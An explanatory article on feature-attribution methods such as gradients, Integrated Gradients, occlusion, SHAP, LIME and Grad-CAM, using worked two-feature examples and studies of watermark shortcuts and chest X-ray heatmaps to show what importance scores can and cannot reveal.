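# Feature attribution for images, tabular data and text: what importance scores can and cannot tell a reader

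## What attribution scores are and how they are computed

Feature attribution is a family of techniques for explaining individual predictions of machine-learning models. Each gives every part of the input (a pixel, a column of a table, a word) a number meant to express how much that part mattered to the prediction. Most of the techniques in wide use date from 2013 to 2017, when neural networks became very accurate but even their builders could say little about how they worked. One of the ideas behind them, the Shapley value, is much older. Lloyd Shapley published it in 1953 as a way to divide the payoff of a cooperative game among its players.

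Most people see attribution scores as a picture. A radiology tool may lay a heatmap over a chest X-ray, with warm colours on the regions that scored high. A credit model's report may include a bar chart with one bar for each column of the applicant's record, such as income, years in the job and missed payments, with some bars pointing right and others left. A program that classifies film reviews as favourable or unfavourable may print a review with "charming" in red and "dull" in blue. Each of these displays shows a list of numbers, one for each part of the input, and what a reader can conclude from a long bar or a red patch depends on how those numbers were computed.

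### The terms

A model here is a function f that turns an input x into a number, its output. A classifier has one output per class, so someone must choose a class before computing any attribution scores. A network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes has 1,000 possible heatmaps for a single photograph. Someone must also choose whether to express the output as a probability p, as the raw class score that the network converts into a probability in its last step, or as the log-odds, log(p/(1−p)), a scale on which many classifiers add up evidence. This choice can change the attribution scores. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) preferred raw class scores to probabilities for visualising image networks, because the probability of one class can rise when only the scores of the others fall.

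An attribution score is the number a method gives one feature for one prediction of one model. A feature is any part of the input that gets its own score, and it can differ from the quantities the model reads. A text classifier may work on long vectors of numbers that mean nothing to a person, so *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) scores the presence or absence of whole words instead. For images, it scores superpixels, which are contiguous patches of similar pixels. Language models read tokens, which are pieces of text often shorter than a word, so a display that colours each token by its score may show one word in two colours.

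Most scores also need something to compare the prediction with. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, trace this to the way people assign blame, which involves imagining the outcome without the supposed cause. Models usually need a value for every feature and cannot take "no pixel here" or "income unknown" as input, so whoever computes the scores supplies a baseline, an input or set of inputs that represents a feature's absence. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in the preprint survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list the usual candidates: all zeros, the average of the data, random draws from the training data, or something built for the purpose, such as a blurred copy of the image.

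Attribution scores can be signed or unsigned. A signed score is positive if the feature raised the output relative to the baseline and negative if it lowered it. An unsigned score gives only the size of the effect, so a bright pixel on an unsigned heatmap may have raised or lowered the model's output for the class.

Some methods have a property called completeness: the scores add up to the model's output minus its output at the baseline. If φᵢ is the score of feature i, d the number of features and x′ the baseline, then

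φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_d = f(x) − f(x′).

When the baseline is a set of inputs, the average output over the set replaces f(x′), as in the definition used in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022). According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), completeness gives a score's size and sign their meaning. If a method satisfies completeness, a score of 3 represents three units of the model's output, and a reader can add scores together. Scores from other methods may still mean something individually, but they can't be read as shares of a total. Sundararajan and colleagues think completeness matters most when people use the output as a quantity, such as an insurance premium, and less when they only want the top label.

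### Scores from gradients

A model small enough to check by hand shows how the methods differ. Take two features, a and b, and let

f = 2a + b + 3ab.

The output is 6 when a = b = 1, 2 when only a is 1, 1 when only b is 1, and 0 when both are 0. Without the term 3ab, the formula would be 2a + b, an additive model, which is one whose output is a sum of functions of one feature each. Every method worked through below would then score a at 2 and b at 1 against a baseline of zeros. The term 3ab is an interaction, which means the effect of a depends on the value of b. It adds 3 to the output when both features are 1. Nothing in the model determines how much of that 3 belongs to a, and the methods divide it differently.

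Gradient saliency measures how fast the output changes when a feature changes by a tiny amount. Simonyan and colleagues started from the linear case, where the weight on each pixel shows its importance, and approximated a deep network near one image by a linear function whose weights are the derivatives of the class score:

scoreᵢ = |∂f/∂xᵢ|.

One run of back-propagation, the procedure that also computes the derivatives used in training, gives every feature's gradient score. A colour pixel has three derivatives, for red, green and blue, and keeping only the largest in absolute size produces an unsigned map. A common variant, gradient times input, multiplies the signed derivative by the feature's value, xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ, much as someone checking a linear model multiplies each coefficient by the value it applies to.

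In the example, the derivative for a is 2 + 3b = 5 and the derivative for b is 1 + 3a = 4. Both features equal 1, so gradient times input also gives 5 and 4. These scores add up to 9, although the output is 6.

Gradients can also give a decisive feature no credit, which is a worse problem than a wrong total. Sundararajan and colleagues use the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(u) is u if u is positive and 0 otherwise. The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays there. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so the model's only feature gets no credit, even though moving it from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1. Similarly, when a network's confidence in an answer is already high, a small change to the decisive feature no longer moves the output.

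Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed as a remedy, adds up gradients along the way from the baseline to the input:

scoreᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

In practice, one picks a baseline, moves from it to the input in small equal steps along a straight line, and computes the gradient at each step. Each feature's score is its average gradient multiplied by its change from baseline to input. On the flat function, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, which averages to ½. The feature changes by 2, so its score is 1, the full change in output. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the method is complete for any function smooth enough for the integral to exist, which includes ordinary deep networks.

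For the two-feature example with baseline (0,0), the path runs through the points (α, α). Along this path, the derivative with respect to a is 2 + 3α, which averages 3.5, and the derivative with respect to b is 1 + 3α, which averages 2.5. These averages sum to 6, and each feature receives half of the interaction.

A computer approximates the integral with a finite number of steps, and completeness is an easy way to check whether it took enough. In this example, 20 steps give scores of 3.575 and 2.575, which add up to 6.15 instead of 6. A single step gives 5 and 4, the same as gradient times input, because it uses only the gradient at the input and the baseline is zero. Sundararajan and colleagues usually found 20 to 300 steps enough to approximate the integral to within 5 per cent, but used 100 to 1,000 for a highly nonlinear translation system.

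### Scores from removing features

Occlusion needs no calculus. Cover or replace one feature, run the model again, and record the drop:

scoreᵢ = f(x) − f(x with feature i replaced).

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the network's probability for the correct class at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply when the square hid the dog's face, and the network's top prediction became "tennis ball".

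In the example, setting a to 0 leaves an output of 1, so a scores 6 − 1 = 5. Setting b to 0 leaves 2, so b scores 4. These scores match the gradient only because the formula is linear in each feature taken alone. On the flat function above, occlusion gives 1 where the gradient gives 0. The scores total 9 because removing either feature also removes the interaction, so each score includes the full 3. Occlusion scores can also total too little. If f is the larger of a and b and both equal 1, removing either one leaves the output unchanged, so both score 0.

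Shapley values deal with this by varying which other features are present at the time. Start from the baseline and add the features one at a time, noting how much the output moves as each arrives. Then do the same for every possible order and average. Written as a formula over all groups S of features that leave out i,

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where |S| is the number of features in the group and v(S) is the output when only the features in S are present. The factor in front is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. With two features there are two orders. If a comes first, it moves the output from 0 to 2 and b then moves it to 6, so the gains are 2 and 4. If b comes first, the gains are 1 for b and 5 for a. The averages are 3.5 for a and 2.5 for b, which add up to 6.

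Integrated Gradients gives the same scores here, but it does not always agree with the Shapley value. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with a function that returns the smaller of its two inputs. For the input (1, 3) the output is 1, and the baseline is (0, 0). The first feature is always the smaller one along the straight path between them, so Integrated Gradients gives it the full score of 1. The Shapley value gives each feature ½, because neither can raise the minimum alone. They call a preference between the two answers "somewhat subjective", and it is hard to see what fact about the function would decide it.

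SHAP is a family of methods that estimate Shapley values for machine-learning models. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) provides its theoretical basis. Among all methods whose scores form a sum of one number per feature plus a constant, the paper shows that only Shapley values meet three conditions: the sum equals the model's output; a feature missing from the input scores 0; and if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are, its score does not fall. The theorem determines the formula once v is given, but much of the judgement lies in choosing v, because someone has to decide what the output is when some features are absent.

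SHAP handles absent features by averaging over the values they could take, so v(S) is the expected output given the features that are present. Suppose the data consist of four equally common rows, (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1). The average output over them, which SHAP calls the base value, is 2.25. Knowing only that a = 1 raises the expected output to 4, and knowing only that b = 1 raises it to 3.5. The gain from adding a is therefore 1.75 if it comes first and 2.5 if it comes second, an average of 2.125. For b the average is 1.625. The two scores add up to 3.75, the difference between the base value of 2.25 and the output of 6 for (1,1). Software often simplifies the averaging by treating features as independent, an assumption that holds for these four rows but fails when features are correlated.

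Shapley values take a lot of computing time because twenty features form more than a million groups, and the number doubles with each further feature. Programs therefore sample some of the orders or groups, except for models built from decision trees, where TreeSHAP uses the tree structure to compute exact values quickly. Both occlusion and Shapley values also require running the model on mixtures of input and baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues suspected that mixtures unlike anything in the training data could distort the scores.

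### Scores from a fitted line

LIME, from Ribeiro and colleagues, treats the model as a sealed box and fits a simple one to its answers. It makes many altered copies z of one input by switching features off at random, runs the model on each copy, gives copies close to the original more weight, and looks for the linear model g that makes

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

as small as possible. Here π(z) is the weight of a copy and Ω(g) is a penalty on complexity. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues used the penalty to cap the number of words in the explanation, so that a person could take it in. The coefficients of g are the scores. With 5,000 copies, explaining one prediction of a forest of 1,000 decision trees took them under three seconds on a laptop, while an image network took around ten minutes.

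The example has only four possible copies. If we leave out the penalty and allow g a constant term, fitting it with equal weights gives coefficients of 3.5 and 2.5. Weights of 1 for the original, ½ for each copy with one feature off and ¼ for the copy with both off give coefficients of 4 and 3. As the weighting increasingly favours near copies, the coefficients approach 5 and 4, the occlusion scores. These differences come only from the definition of "nearby", since the model stays the same. Because LIME does not guarantee completeness, the total can also change, here from 6 to 7 and then towards 9.

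Lundberg and Lee objected that LIME's weights for the copies are chosen by rule of thumb, and derived weights that make the same regression return Shapley values. These weights are infinite for the copy with every feature on and the copy with every feature off, so the line must match the model at both. In the example, g must equal 6 at (1,1) and 0 at (0,0), and the coefficients that best fit the remaining two copies are 3.5 and 2.5. This procedure, Kernel SHAP, works on any model.

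LIME can explain a prediction only in terms of the features it turns on and off. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". Because the tone covers the whole picture, no superpixel can explain the label. They also acknowledge that a model may be too nonlinear, even close to the input, for a linear approximation to fit, and they suggest measuring the fit and showing the result to the user.

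Grad-CAM values and attention weights also often appear in the same displays. Grad-CAM takes the internal maps from a late layer of a convolutional image network, weights them by their average gradients, sums them, discards negative values and enlarges the result to fit the picture. Sarpong and Commey describe it as a coarse regional map rather than a complete decomposition. Attention weights set how much each token draws on the others inside a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models. Researchers dispute whether these weights explain a prediction at all.

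### One prediction against averages

Each of these scores concerns a single prediction, but reports on a model often show an average over a dataset. They usually average the absolute scores, because positive and negative scores tend to cancel. In the four-row dataset, the SHAP scores of a are 2.125, 1.375, −1.375 and −2.125, which average 0. Their absolute values average 1.75, against 1.25 for b. So a is the more important feature over the dataset, but its score isn't 1.75 in any of the four rows, and the average doesn't show whether a raised or lowered a prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues note that a feature that matters greatly over a dataset may not matter in a particular case, and that a feature that hardly matters overall may decide it.

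### What the baseline does to the answer

The baseline so far has been (0,0). If the model and the prediction stay the same but the baseline changes to (1,0), the baseline output is 2, which leaves 4 units to explain. Feature a has the same value in the baseline and the input, so it scores 0, and feature b scores 4. Integrated Gradients, Shapley values and occlusion all give these scores. The plain gradient uses no baseline, so its scores stay at 5 and 4. Sarpong and Commey show the same effect of changing the baseline for the product of two features, where the scores go from ½ and ½ to 0 and 1. They regard both pairs as valid, each for a different comparison.

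Suppose a means that a loan applicant has a guarantor and b that she has a steady income. With baseline (0,0), the scores account for why she got 6 when an applicant with neither gets 0. With baseline (1,0), they account for why she got 6 when an applicant with only a guarantor gets 2. Both of these applicants have a guarantor, so the guarantor cannot be the reason for the difference. A reader who concluded from the first chart that a matters more than b would conclude the opposite from the second.

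The scores from the different methods are all correct, but they measure different things and can't replace one another. The gradient of 5 is the rate at which the output rises as a increases from its current value. The occlusion score of 5 is how much the output would fall if a dropped to 0 and b stayed the same. The Shapley value of 3.5 is the average increase in the output from adding a, taken over both orders of adding the features. The Integrated Gradients score of 3.5 is the part of the output's rise that comes through a when both features grow together from 0.

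A complete score accounts for the difference in output from the baseline, so it can be positive even when raising the feature slightly would lower the output. For example, if f(x) = x(3 − x) and the baseline is 0, the output and the score at x = 2 are both 2, but raising x a little lowers the output. Bilodeau and colleagues prove a more general result for methods that are both complete and linear, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Linear here means that in a model without interactions, each feature gets the score it would get on its own. For models as flexible as typical neural networks, using such scores alone to predict whether the output rises or falls as a feature changes near the input can do no better than random guessing.

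### Five choices behind a score

Sarpong and Commey classify attribution methods by five design choices, which are often implicit. The two-feature example illustrates most of them.

- The value function fixes what the output is when only some features are present. Setting absent features to 0 gave Shapley values of 3.5 and 2.5; averaging over four rows of data gave 2.125 and 1.625.
- The reference is the baseline: (0,0) or (1,0).
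- The path is the route from baseline to input. The straight line gave 3.5 and 2.5. Raising a to 1 first and then b would give 2 and 4, and the opposite route 5 and 1, all with the same total of 6.
- The perturbation distribution fixes which altered copies of the input count, and for how much. It is what moved LIME's score for a from 3.5 to 4.
- The conservation rule applies to methods such as layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT, which hand the output back through a network layer by layer. The rule states which quantity has to keep the same total on the way.

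The list leaves out two decisions made before any method runs: which output to explain and what to count as a feature. Sarpong and Commey begin a reporting checklist with these decisions and a request that authors state whether they dropped the sign of the scores, clipped large values, smoothed or rescaled before drawing them. Readers who see only the finished picture need to know about this processing because identical scores can produce very different heatmaps.

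### Images, tables and text

The same formulas apply to all three kinds of data, but conventions differ, mostly in how they represent a missing feature. For images, Sundararajan and colleagues used an all-black image, while Ribeiro and colleagues greyed out superpixels. In a table, zero is often a real and unusual value (an income of 0, an age of 0), so values from other rows are a more natural replacement. In text, one can delete the word or replace the vector of numbers that represents it inside the model with zeros. No real word has an all-zero vector, but Sundararajan and colleagues found that this works, and their explanation is that training tends to give unimportant words vectors close to zero.

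| Data | What counts as a feature | What usually stands for its absence | Is the sign normally shown? | What the reader sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | A pixel, a superpixel or a square patch | A black, grey or blurred area | Often not: gradient saliency keeps only sizes and Grad-CAM drops negative values | A heatmap over the picture |
| Table | The value in one column | Values from other rows, averaged, or the column's mean | Yes | Bars to the right and left of a starting value |
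| Text | A word or a token | The word deleted, or its vector set to zero | Usually, by two colours; attention weights have no sign | The text with coloured words |

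## Reading a heatmap over an image

A heatmap starts as a grid of numbers, which software converts in several steps, losing information at each one. The software merges the colour channels into one number per pixel, may drop the negative values, stretches a coarse grid to the size of the photograph and assigns colours to what remains.

### From scores to colours

If the gradients of the "dog" score at one colour pixel are 0.02 for red, −0.05 for green and 0.01 for blue, gradient saliency gives the pixel a value of 0.05, the largest of the three in absolute value. The map doesn't show that this value came from the green channel, or that more green would lower the score. A pixel whose largest gradient is +0.05, for red, gets the same shade, even though more red would raise the score. Other programs average the absolute values, which gives about 0.027 here, or add the signed values, which gives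 −0.02, the rate at which the score changes when all three channels increase equally.

Grad-CAM heatmaps have low resolution. A typical convolutional network takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels and halves its width and height five times, so the maps in its last convolutional layer have only 7 by 7 cells. Grad-CAM computes one value per cell. Software then stretches these 49 values over 50,176 pixels, so each cell covers a square 32 pixels wide, and usually blends neighbouring cells, which produces the smooth contours on the screen. If a highlighted patch seems to follow the edge of a dog's ear, the fit is partly luck, because no value in the map describes anything smaller than a cell. Each cell's value also depends on more of the image than the square beneath it, because earlier layers have mixed in information from neighbouring positions.

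Grad-CAM also loses information when it sets negative values to 0. Suppose two internal maps have weights of 0.5 and −0.8, and their values in one cell are 2 and 3. The weighted sum is 1 − 2.4 = −1.4, which counts as evidence against the class under this method, but the heatmap shows 0, the same as for a cell where both maps are 0.

Integrated Gradients multiplies each pixel's difference from a baseline by an average gradient, so a black pixel scores 0 against an all-black baseline, however strongly the model responds to it. With an average gradient of 10, a dark grey pixel of brightness 0.02 scores only 0.2, while a pixel of brightness 0.9 scores 9. A map for a black cat on a pale sofa may therefore highlight the sofa. Air appears dark on a chest X-ray, so a black baseline lowers the scores of the pixels that reveal a pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall). A white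 baseline causes the same problem for white pixels. Comparing maps from both baselines exposes the problem. It also helps to check what colour zero represents in the model's input, since many programs first subtract an average colour, which makes a grid of zeros a greyish picture rather than a black one.

Display settings can affect how a heatmap looks as much as the scores do. The table shows the brightness of five neighbouring pixels, with scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 40, under four common settings. Brightness is given as a percentage of the brightest shade.

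| Display setting | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness proportional to the score | 2.5 | 5 | 7.5 | 10 | 100 |
| Scores above 4 clipped to 4 | 25 | 50 | 75 | 100 | 100 |
| Each score averaged with its neighbours | 7 | 9 | 14 | 71 | 100 |
| Only the top fifth shown | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The first row looks like one bright dot and the second like a gradual slope. In the third, pixel 4 is bright because of the pixel next to it. Smoothing distorts the heatmap more when scores can be positive or negative. Neighbouring pixels with scores of +3 and −3 average to 0 and disappear, but both stay bright if the program takes absolute values before smoothing.

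Most programs also rescale every image separately, so that its highest score gets the hottest colour. A map with a top score of 0.4 then looks as intense as one with a top score of 40, so brightness can't be meaningfully compared between two patients or two photographs unless the maps share a scale. Percentile cutoffs have a similar effect. A display that keeps the top tenth of 256 patches will mark about 26 of them even if the model ignores the image. Rainbow scales change hue abruptly at certain values, which can create the appearance of an outline where the scores change only gradually. A two-colour scale for signed scores misleads if its neutral shade isn't at zero.

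### What a bright region leaves open

Even a carefully drawn heatmap shows only a location. If it highlights the flank of a zebra, the model may have responded to the stripes, to the black and white, or to the outline of a horse-like body, since the same pixels contain all three. To separate them, someone has to change one property and keep the others. Tinting the zebra brown tests the colour. Cutting the picture into small tiles and shuffling them destroys the outline but leaves much of the texture. Some properties, like the sepia tone in the example from Ribeiro and colleagues, have no location.

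A bright region may count for or against a class, because an unsigned map shows the size of an effect but not its direction. A signed map shows the direction too, but only for the chosen class. For example, the same whiskers can be bright in unsigned maps for both "cat" and "dog" because they raise the "cat" score and lower the "dog" score.

### The horse and the watermark

All of this assumes that the scores depend mainly on what the model learned, and a well-known case from 2019 seemed to show that they do. Lapuschkin and colleagues applied layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to a classifier that distinguished horses from cars. The heatmap highlighted a photographer's watermark that was more common in one class than in the other, and they credited LRP with exposing the model's reliance on it. The case has since become an example of how heatmaps are supposed to help, by revealing a spurious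 feature that nobody had thought to look for.

In *Feature salience* (February 2026), Clark, Oliveira and colleagues asked whether a heatmap would have looked different if the model had not relied on a watermark. They took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs and made three versions of the set. In the first, a translucent logo covers a fixed spot near the top of 80 per cent of the dog photographs and 20 per cent of the cat photographs, so it helps to tell them apart. In the second, the logo appears on half of each, so it is uninformative. The third has no watermarks. They trained 25 convolutional networks on each version, using five random splits of the data and five random starting points.

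The networks trained on the first version learned the shortcut. The table gives their AUROC multiplied by 100. AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture, so a score of 50 in the table is no better than guessing and 100 is perfect.

| Watermark in training | Tested with it mostly on dogs | Tested with it on half of each | Tested without it |
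|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly on dogs | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| On half of each | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| Absent | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

In the top row, performance falls by 13 points when the watermark no longer correlates with the label. Networks trained on images where the watermark appeared equally often on cats and dogs perform almost the same after the change. A good shortcut detector should therefore give very different results for these two groups.

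Clark and colleagues then gave every network the same test photographs with and without the watermark, and scored the pixels with five methods: Integrated Gradients, two variants of LRP, Gradient SHAP (which averages gradients over several baselines) and Deconvolution (which sends a network's internal signals back to the pixels and drops the negative ones). For each map, they divided the average absolute score inside the watermark's area by the average over the whole image. A ratio of 1 means the area is no more important than the rest of the picture. The ratio was close to 1 without the watermark and around 2 with it, and this held for all five methods and all three kinds of training.

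Whether the test image carried a watermark explained between 45 per cent (Deconvolution) and 67 per cent (LRP-ε, a variant of LRP) of the variation in this ratio, as measured by R². Whether the watermark had been informative in training explained only 2 or 3 per cent. Scores were slightly higher for the informative watermark, as expected, and with so many images the difference was highly statistically significant. But the two sets of ratios overlap so much that a reader with a single heatmap can't tell which kind of network produced it.

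Training history explained more of the variation, 8 to 31 per cent, when the comparison covered all three groups, including the networks trained without watermarks. This was mostly because the watermark scored highest in those networks, whereas someone looking for shortcuts would want it to score lowest there.

Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps mainly follow salience, meaning how much a structure stands out in the picture. They compared the maps with the output of a Laplace filter, an edge detector that measures how much each pixel differs from its neighbours, without using a trained model. The filter's output resembled the heatmaps. The watermark's presence explained 39 per cent of the variation in the ratio for the filter's output and 51 per cent for the photograph's raw brightness values.

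They also reversed the colour coding, so that 0 stood for white and 1 for black, and retrained the networks. The pictures contained the same information and the networks performed equally well. Yet with Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, adding the watermark now lowered the importance of its area. Integrated Gradients did the same, except in the networks trained without watermarks. This is probably because these methods multiply by a pixel's value or by its distance from a baseline. If the baseline is zero, a bright pixel is multiplied by 0.8 under the usual coding but by only 0.2 under the reversed one. This is the black-pixel problem again, and here it is strong enough to reverse a result. Deconvolution and the other LRP variant, LRP-αβ, kept scoring the watermark high, which is consistent with a sensitivity to edges.

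A second experiment dealt with lightness, a property that has no location. Clark and colleagues trained networks to tell animals from vehicles in 30,000 photographs, described each pixel by hue, lightness and saturation, and measured how much of the total importance went to lightness. In one version of the data, they darkened half of the animals and brightened half of the vehicles. Networks trained on this version reached an AUROC of 96.8 on similar pictures but 64.3 when brightness no longer correlated with the label, so they had relied on it heavily. Four of the five methods gave lightness more importance in bright pictures and less in dark ones, regardless of what the network had learned. The fifth, deconvolution, gave lightness extra importance in both darkened and brightened pictures, and only for the networks that had used lightness as a shortcut.

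If a map marks a watermark about as strongly whether or not the model relies on it, the mark is little evidence of reliance. In the 2019 finding, the watermark was unevenly distributed across classes and the map did mark it. But the evidence came from checking how often the watermark appeared in each class, which the map prompted someone to do.

The result is limited because Clark and colleagues tested one type of network on small images with each method's default settings, and did not control for what the cats and dogs themselves contributed. They also took the absolute values of the scores. A signed map for "dog" might well separate the two main groups, because an informative watermark should push consistently towards "dog" and an uninformative one should not. The high scores in networks that had never seen a watermark are weaker evidence against the methods than they appear, because the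 bottom row of the table shows that the unfamiliar logo slightly disrupted those networks. The stronger evidence comes from the networks trained with the watermark on half of each class. Their accuracy barely depended on the watermark, but their maps still highlighted it. These networks may have used it to subtract its effect from the fur underneath (statisticians call such a feature a suppressor), but a reader who took the highlighted logo for a shortcut would still be wrong.

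### Chest X-rays and the radiologist's outline

Medical images allow a different check, because a heatmap can be compared with a radiologist's outline of the disease. In 2022 Saporta and colleagues published this comparison in *Nature Machine Intelligence* for seven saliency methods and ten conditions common on chest X-rays. According to Eurasia Review's *Common Approach To Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready For Prime Time*, all seven methods located the conditions consistently less well than radiologists did. Pranav Rajpurkar, who led the study, concluded that the maps are "not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions", as Ridley also reported in *Solving the 'black box'*. *XBench* (2025), a later benchmark, notes that such maps often miss small or fine-grained abnormalities. This is expected of Grad-CAM, because it gives a nodule 10 pixels wide the same value as everything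 else in its cell.

Recent work has moved to vision-language models, which take an image and a question ("Is there a pleural effusion?") and answer in words. Their heatmaps often show attention weights for each patch of the image. *Attention Without Grounding* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) audited three versions of MedGemma-4B, a medical model from Google, along with several other systems. On 637 X-rays with boxes drawn by radiologists, the base version's attention overlapped the correct box by 0.037 on average, less than it overlapped boxes that the researchers had moved or placed at random (0.042 to 0.052). On another 643 X-rays with precise outlines drawn by radiologists, no heatmap method put more than 22 per cent of its total score inside the outline for any of the vision-language models.

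The 22 per cent is better than it sounds. A uniform map would put 15 per cent of its total inside an outline that covers 15 per cent of the picture, so the figure needs a baseline. Sadanandan and Behzadan included two ordinary X-ray classifiers as positive controls, expecting their maps to highlight the disease, and the Grad-CAM map of one put 20.9 per cent inside the outline. The comparison with misplaced boxes is more informative because it shows how well a map would score by chance.

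A heatmap can also overlap well with the region a radiologist marked because of anatomy alone. An enlarged heart is always where the heart is, and fluid around the lungs tends to collect at the bottom. Researchers at the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad compared four models' heatmaps with radiologists' regions in an audit accepted for the 2026 medical-imaging conference MICCAI. On typical cases, the maps located disease no better than templates built from the average position of each condition, according to iXBT's *Медицинский ИИ научился рисовать красивые тепловые карты* (2026). Two of the models, MAIRA-2 and MedGemma, located disease from the image itself, but only on unusual cases, where it lay away from its average position. A fixed template would therefore also pass a check on a typical case.

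The same audit found that the ranking of models depends on how their maps are judged. MAIRA-2's maps had the best overlap with the marked regions, but in a 124-case reader study, two radiologists rated MedGemma's maps higher, as The New Indian Express reported. The researchers' explanation is that radiologists also need to see the tissue around an abnormality to judge its extent, so a broader map can be more useful than a tight one. With only two readers, the disagreement may partly reflect their taste. Still, it shows that "agrees with radiologists" can mean either that the map matches an outline a radiologist drew or that it looks right to a radiologist who sees it. Neither tests whether the model used the region. Syed Faizan, the audit's principal investigator, suggested that the models may diagnose first and place the heatmap afterwards, since they located disease less well when the researchers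 withheld diagnostic information.

### Covering the region

Checking whether a heatmap is faithful requires a test on the model, and the simplest is occlusion. Sadanandan and Behzadan divided each X-ray into 256 patches, hid them one at a time and recorded how much the model's preference for its answer dropped. They then compared the ranking of the patches by this drop with their ranking by attention. The rank correlation is 1 when the two orders match and 0 when they are unrelated. It was −0.098, −0.050 and −0.168 for the three main versions of MedGemma, and −0.117 for Qwen3-VL-8B, a general-purpose model. Integrated Gradients did no better than attention.

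These values are negative but small, and on a second collection of 300 questions per model the MedGemma correlations were slightly positive, at 0.05 to 0.06. The attention maps carry almost no information about which patch matters when hidden, so the negative values are not evidence that the models rely on the dark parts of their heatmaps. LLaVA-RAD had the highest correlation in the study, 0.137, but it gave the same answer without the image in 99.1 per cent of cases, so its attention agreed weakly with an occlusion map that was nearly empty.

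Occlusion can miss duplicated evidence, as in the example with the larger of a and b. An enlarged heart covers dozens of patches, so hiding one of them may not change the output of a model that correctly relies on the heart. A low correlation between attention and single-patch occlusion therefore doesn't show which map is wrong. Hiding the whole region at once avoids most of this problem.

In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) tested the answers of eight systems on 452 X-rays with a finding that a radiologist had marked. They used no heatmaps. When they blacked out the marked region, MedGemma-1.5-4B changed 33.5 per cent of its correct answers, Gemma-4-26B 29.8 per cent and Qwen3-VL-32B 17.5 per cent. A mask of the same size in a far corner changed between 3 and 10 per cent. The marked region therefore matters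 more than an arbitrary one, but each of these models kept about two thirds or more of its correct answers without it. In the cases where the answer stayed the same, a heatmap that matched the radiologist's box would look like an excellent explanation, even though the model gives that answer without seeing what is in the box.

Some of those unchanged answers have harmless explanations. In 176 of the 452 cases the finding had more than one box, and Lotfinia and colleagues covered only one at a time. A yes-or-no answer can also stay the same while the model's confidence in it falls sharply. But the figures were similar in the 276 cases with a single box, ranging from 13 to 38 per cent across the three models.

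Two other systems in the study show that using an image is different from relying on one location in it. LLaVA-Med-7B answered yes to every question it answered, whatever the image. One could still draw its attention as a heatmap, and all its answers would be correct on these 452 X-rays, because they all contain the finding. A simple classifier built on features of the whole X-ray clearly used the image. It changed 59.5 per cent of its correct answers when Lotfinia and colleagues swapped in another patient's X-ray with the opposite diagnosis, and it was the most accurate of the eight systems on questions about whether a finding was present. But covering the marked region changed only 6.3 per cent of its correct answers. It seems to have used evidence from across the X-ray, and for a model like that, a heatmap with one hot spot would be misleading wherever the spot fell.

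If a model relies on the wrong part of the image, a faithful heatmap should therefore miss the region a radiologist outlined, and that miss is the most useful thing about the map. An unfaithful map can still land on the outline, because diseases have usual places. Overlap is evidence of a method's faithfulness only when separate evidence shows that the model depends on the outlined region.

Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, built a test set on this principle. They kept a case only if the model answered correctly, changed its answer when an image editor removed the disease from the expert's region, and kept its answer when the editor altered the background. That left 3,940 cases across six models in which the answer depends on the expert's region. They then measured how well 11 attribution methods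 found that region, scoring each by the overlap between its box and the expert's, as a percentage of the area the two boxes cover together.

The best of the existing methods, which weights attention by gradients, scored 39 per cent on one of the three datasets. The area it marked included 99.9 per cent of the expert's region, but only 39 per cent of that area lay inside the region. A box around nearly the whole X-ray would score about the same. Occlusion scored 22 per cent with a much smaller box, 60 per cent of which lay inside the expert's region. Xiong and colleagues' own method, MedFocus, covers up whole anatomical structures, such as the heart or a lung, and picks the one that changes the output most. It scored 54 per cent on the same dataset, from which it also takes its list of structures, and 15 per cent on the hardest dataset, where occlusion scored 14.

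### Choosing what to test

Heatmaps are still useful for suggesting what to test. *Cross-modal triage network* (2026) describes a model that sorts chest X-rays by urgency. Experts graded 116 of its heatmaps and found 54.3 per cent clinically acceptable. Another 26.7 per cent missed the disease, mostly because the hot spot fell on high-contrast hardware such as pacemaker leads. The model may have learned that patients with pacemakers tend to be sicker, which would be a shortcut. Or the lead may be bright in the heatmap because it is bright in the X-ray, as Clark and colleagues' results would suggest. The heatmap looks the same in both cases, but it shows the hospital which part of the X-ray to cover to test these explanations.

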